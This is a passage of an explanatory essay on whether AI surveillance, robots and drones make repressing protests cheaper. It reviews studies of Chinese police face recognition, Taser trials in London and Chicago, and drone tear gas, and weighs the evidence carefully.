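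AI software has improved a great deal since then, but crowd control also takes physical work. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once factories mass-produce them. A robot can replace a police officer at those prices only if it can do the officer's job, and Davidson and colleagues accept that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

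The argument also applies better to coups than to protests. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Plotters may need only a few people for a day. A government facing mass protests has to control streets in several cities, perhaps for months, and then arrest, guard and try people. A robot force could therefore be large enough for a coup long before it could replace a police force.

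Police robots might also reject unlawful orders. If thousands of them ran on the same software, they could all refuse at once, which would be more complete than any mutiny. A ruler who expected this would look for different software. Davidson and colleagues want governments to set rules for the use of AI and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. They designed these measures for democracies, and they would do little in a country where nobody can hold the head of state to the rules.

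Partial automation could weaken the check on rulers much sooner. Suppose ten drone operators could do work that used to take 200 officers. Finding ten people who will obey any order is much easier than finding 200. Garrido and Roncken also attribute some defections to the emotional effect of seeing force used on defenceless people, which is probably weaker when operators see it on a screen. Four resignations would cripple a team of ten specialists, but ten people are few enough to pay well and watch closely, so the ruler probably still gains.

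### Face recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI suppresses protest is about face recognition, which does not physically hurt anyone. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied police purchases of the technology in Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province.

Their data on unrest come from GDELT, which uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. They found 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To identify the purchases, they matched almost three million government contracts with a list of 7,837 face-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

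Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity varies), police AI contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests police were reacting to it.

Something else, such as fast economic growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but gives police no other obvious reason to buy face recognition. An algorithm chose the weather conditions that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Using only the unrest that these conditions predicted, they estimated a larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, the method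 splits the data at random, and the median result over 100 splits was 0.24, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Testing whether the technology works is harder. Police buy it where they have had trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places where police already had more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

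unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × (weather × earlier police AI purchases) + other terms

The other terms include the AI purchases on their own, lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affected the whole country. If face recognition suppresses protest, *b* should be negative. In the baseline version *a* was 0.92 and *b* was −0.23, so an increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter.

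That estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half, and it is not statistically significant at the 5% level in two of the four versions of the model. Other checks support the finding. Face recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, which counts against the idea that well-run cities both buy more technology and have fewer protests.

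Police AI combined with high-resolution cameras had a larger estimated effect, cutting the weather's influence on unrest by more than half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. But in average weather, prefectures with more of both had more unrest, probably because police buy the equipment where trouble is growing. The result is therefore good evidence that AI dampens surges of unrest, but weaker evidence that it lowers the total.

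The findings on staff come closest to addressing cost. Police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This fits the claim that software replaces some officers. But the findings cover only new hires, not the whole force, and the main estimates count contracts rather than money, so they don't show whether the police saved any money.

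The study's data record unrest but not how police handled it, so they cannot show how AI affects the use of physical force. Face recognition may have deterred people who feared being identified, or helped police detain organisers in advance. Both would reduce unrest without police using less-lethal weapons, and neither would show how a drone affects a crowd that has already gathered.

Another weakness is the study's reliance on news reports, since police with better technology might also be better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. They also warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

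Two years after winning a police contract that followed local unrest, firms had released about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. One government's spending on control can therefore improve the technology that other governments buy.

### Protest under surveillance

Cheaper surveillance may not lower spending, because the police may make more arrests if each one becomes easier. The political scientist Xu Xu reported in 2021 that Chinese counties with new digital surveillance systems spent more on public security and arrested more activists, while providing fewer public goods. Xu's explanation is that a government that can identify its real opponents has less need to keep everyone else content.

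Surveillance also has limits once a protest is large. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions, despite one of the world's most extensive camera networks. Police later tracked down some participants, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests were probably only one reason, since the virus was already spreading and the restrictions were expensive.

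Hungary tried to use face recognition as a deterrent in 2025. It passed a law that let the authorities ban the Budapest Pride march and let police use the technology to identify and fine people who attended. By most estimates more than 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police later said they would not penalise them. Software can identify the people in a crowd of that size, but officials must still be willing to punish so many. Neither country's experience contradicts the Chinese study, because surveillance can prevent many small protests and still fail to prevent a very large one.

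### Tasers and the total amount of force

AI could also aid repression by making force easier to use. A milder weapon saves lives if police use it instead of a gun, but they might also use it on people they would otherwise have talked to. The best evidence on which of these happens comes from police use of Tasers.

*The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial that compared 400 police shifts that included an officer with a Taser with 400 that did not. The trial ran in the City of London, the capital's financial district, between June 2016 and June 2017. Police used force 23% more often on the Taser shifts than on the others. The officers carrying Tasers used it 48% more often, and their colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts used it 19% more often.

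Officers drew the Taser nine times and fired it twice in a year with 5,981 incidents, according to the University of Cambridge, where Ariel works. The increase therefore came from other kinds of force, which range from handcuffing to CS spray. Ariel attributes the increase to the "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. On this account, suspects become more aggressive when they see an officer's Taser, and the officer responds with more force. Ariel suggested hiding the Tasers.

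Random assignment makes this good evidence that the Tasers caused the increase. The explanation for the increase is less certain. It relies partly on a rise in assaults on officers from three to six, but nine assaults would split at least that unevenly about half the time even if Tasers made no difference. Officers with Tasers may instead have felt more confident about stepping in. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected that the force was unusual and small, with fewer than 700 officers, PoliticsHome reported. The Federation has an interest in wider use of Tasers, but it is right that the financial district is not a typical place to police.

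Chicago offers a larger and longer test. Until March 2010, its police department issued Tasers only to sergeants and training officers. It then gave about 400 to ordinary patrol officers. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) compares the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among sergeants, who had Tasers throughout. The comparison is meant to remove the effect of anything that changed for both groups, such as crime. The data cover 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015.

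| Outcome among patrol officers, relative to sergeants | March 2010 to August 2012 | After retraining, from September 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| All use of force | Up about 10% (weak evidence) | Down about 14% |
| Use of firearms | No significant change | No significant change |
| Injuries per incident, officers | Down | Down |
| Injuries per incident, civilians | No significant change | No significant change |

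Patrol officers had 2.63 use-of-force incidents a month per 100 officers after the retraining, almost the same as the 2.59 before they had Tasers. The later fall is estimated relative to sergeants, whose rate rose from 1.62 to 2.03 over the same period. Tasers and retraining prevented an increase if patrol officers would otherwise have followed the same trend. But the fall may not be real if something specific to sergeants caused their rise. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2010, which supports the first explanation.

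The result on guns is also uncertain. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (Ba and Grogger, 2019) again found that Taser use rose sharply while firearm use did not fall. But police shootings are rare, and the 2018 estimates are too imprecise to rule out either a large fall or a modest rise. Officers also wrote the reports themselves, incidents involving juveniles were missing from the data, and the city withheld information on how serious the injuries were.

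Ba and Grogger explain the pattern with a simple model in which an officer weighs the time an incident will take, the risk of someone getting hurt and the risk of being disciplined. If these factors favor a Taser over a gun, it may replace the gun in some incidents. If they also favor a Taser over talking, it will replace some conversations too. A drone operator is in no danger, so the only remaining restraints are time, concern for the people below and the prospect of punishment.

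Police departments can deter misuse through training. By the time Chicago retrained its officers, the Taser's maker had added material to its training on medical risks and on officers' personal liability for excessive force. The officers all retrained at about the same time and on a new model of Taser, so the study cannot isolate the training's effect. Stronger support comes from a 2024 trial in an English police force, where training in conflict management reduced the use of force without making officers more likely to be harmed, according to King's College London.

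Neither Taser study is about crowds. Because tear gas affects everyone nearby, even a small increase in how often police use it would matter.

### What machines do not replace

Automation moves some of the work to other jobs. Chinese police departments that bought face recognition hired a larger share of desk officers, and soldiers still fire the Israeli army's AI-aimed guns in the West Bank. Drones need pilots, repairs, batteries and spare parts. A government that buys drones abroad also depends on foreign suppliers, who can stop selling parts or updating software. The people who do this work can refuse too, although a technician who never sees the crowd may have less reason to.

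Dispersing a protest with machines does not necessarily end it. The 2018 marches in Gaza continued for months despite Israel's tear-gas drones, and the Indian farmers kept their camps for more than a year after Haryana's police first dropped tear gas on them from drones. The drones may still have helped Haryana's government, whose main aim was to keep the farmers out of Delhi.

Force that is easy to use can even backfire if it brings more people onto the streets. Kingma Neu notes that military defections become more likely as a campaign grows. A government that gasses a peaceful crowd because doing so is easy may therefore still risk defections among its soldiers.

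No public study appears to have measured how autonomous less-lethal weapons affect the cost or frequency of force. Police forces that fly remote-controlled drones could supply some of the missing evidence now by publishing how many officers they sent and how often they used gas at similar protests before and after buying the drones, and what the equipment cost to buy and run.
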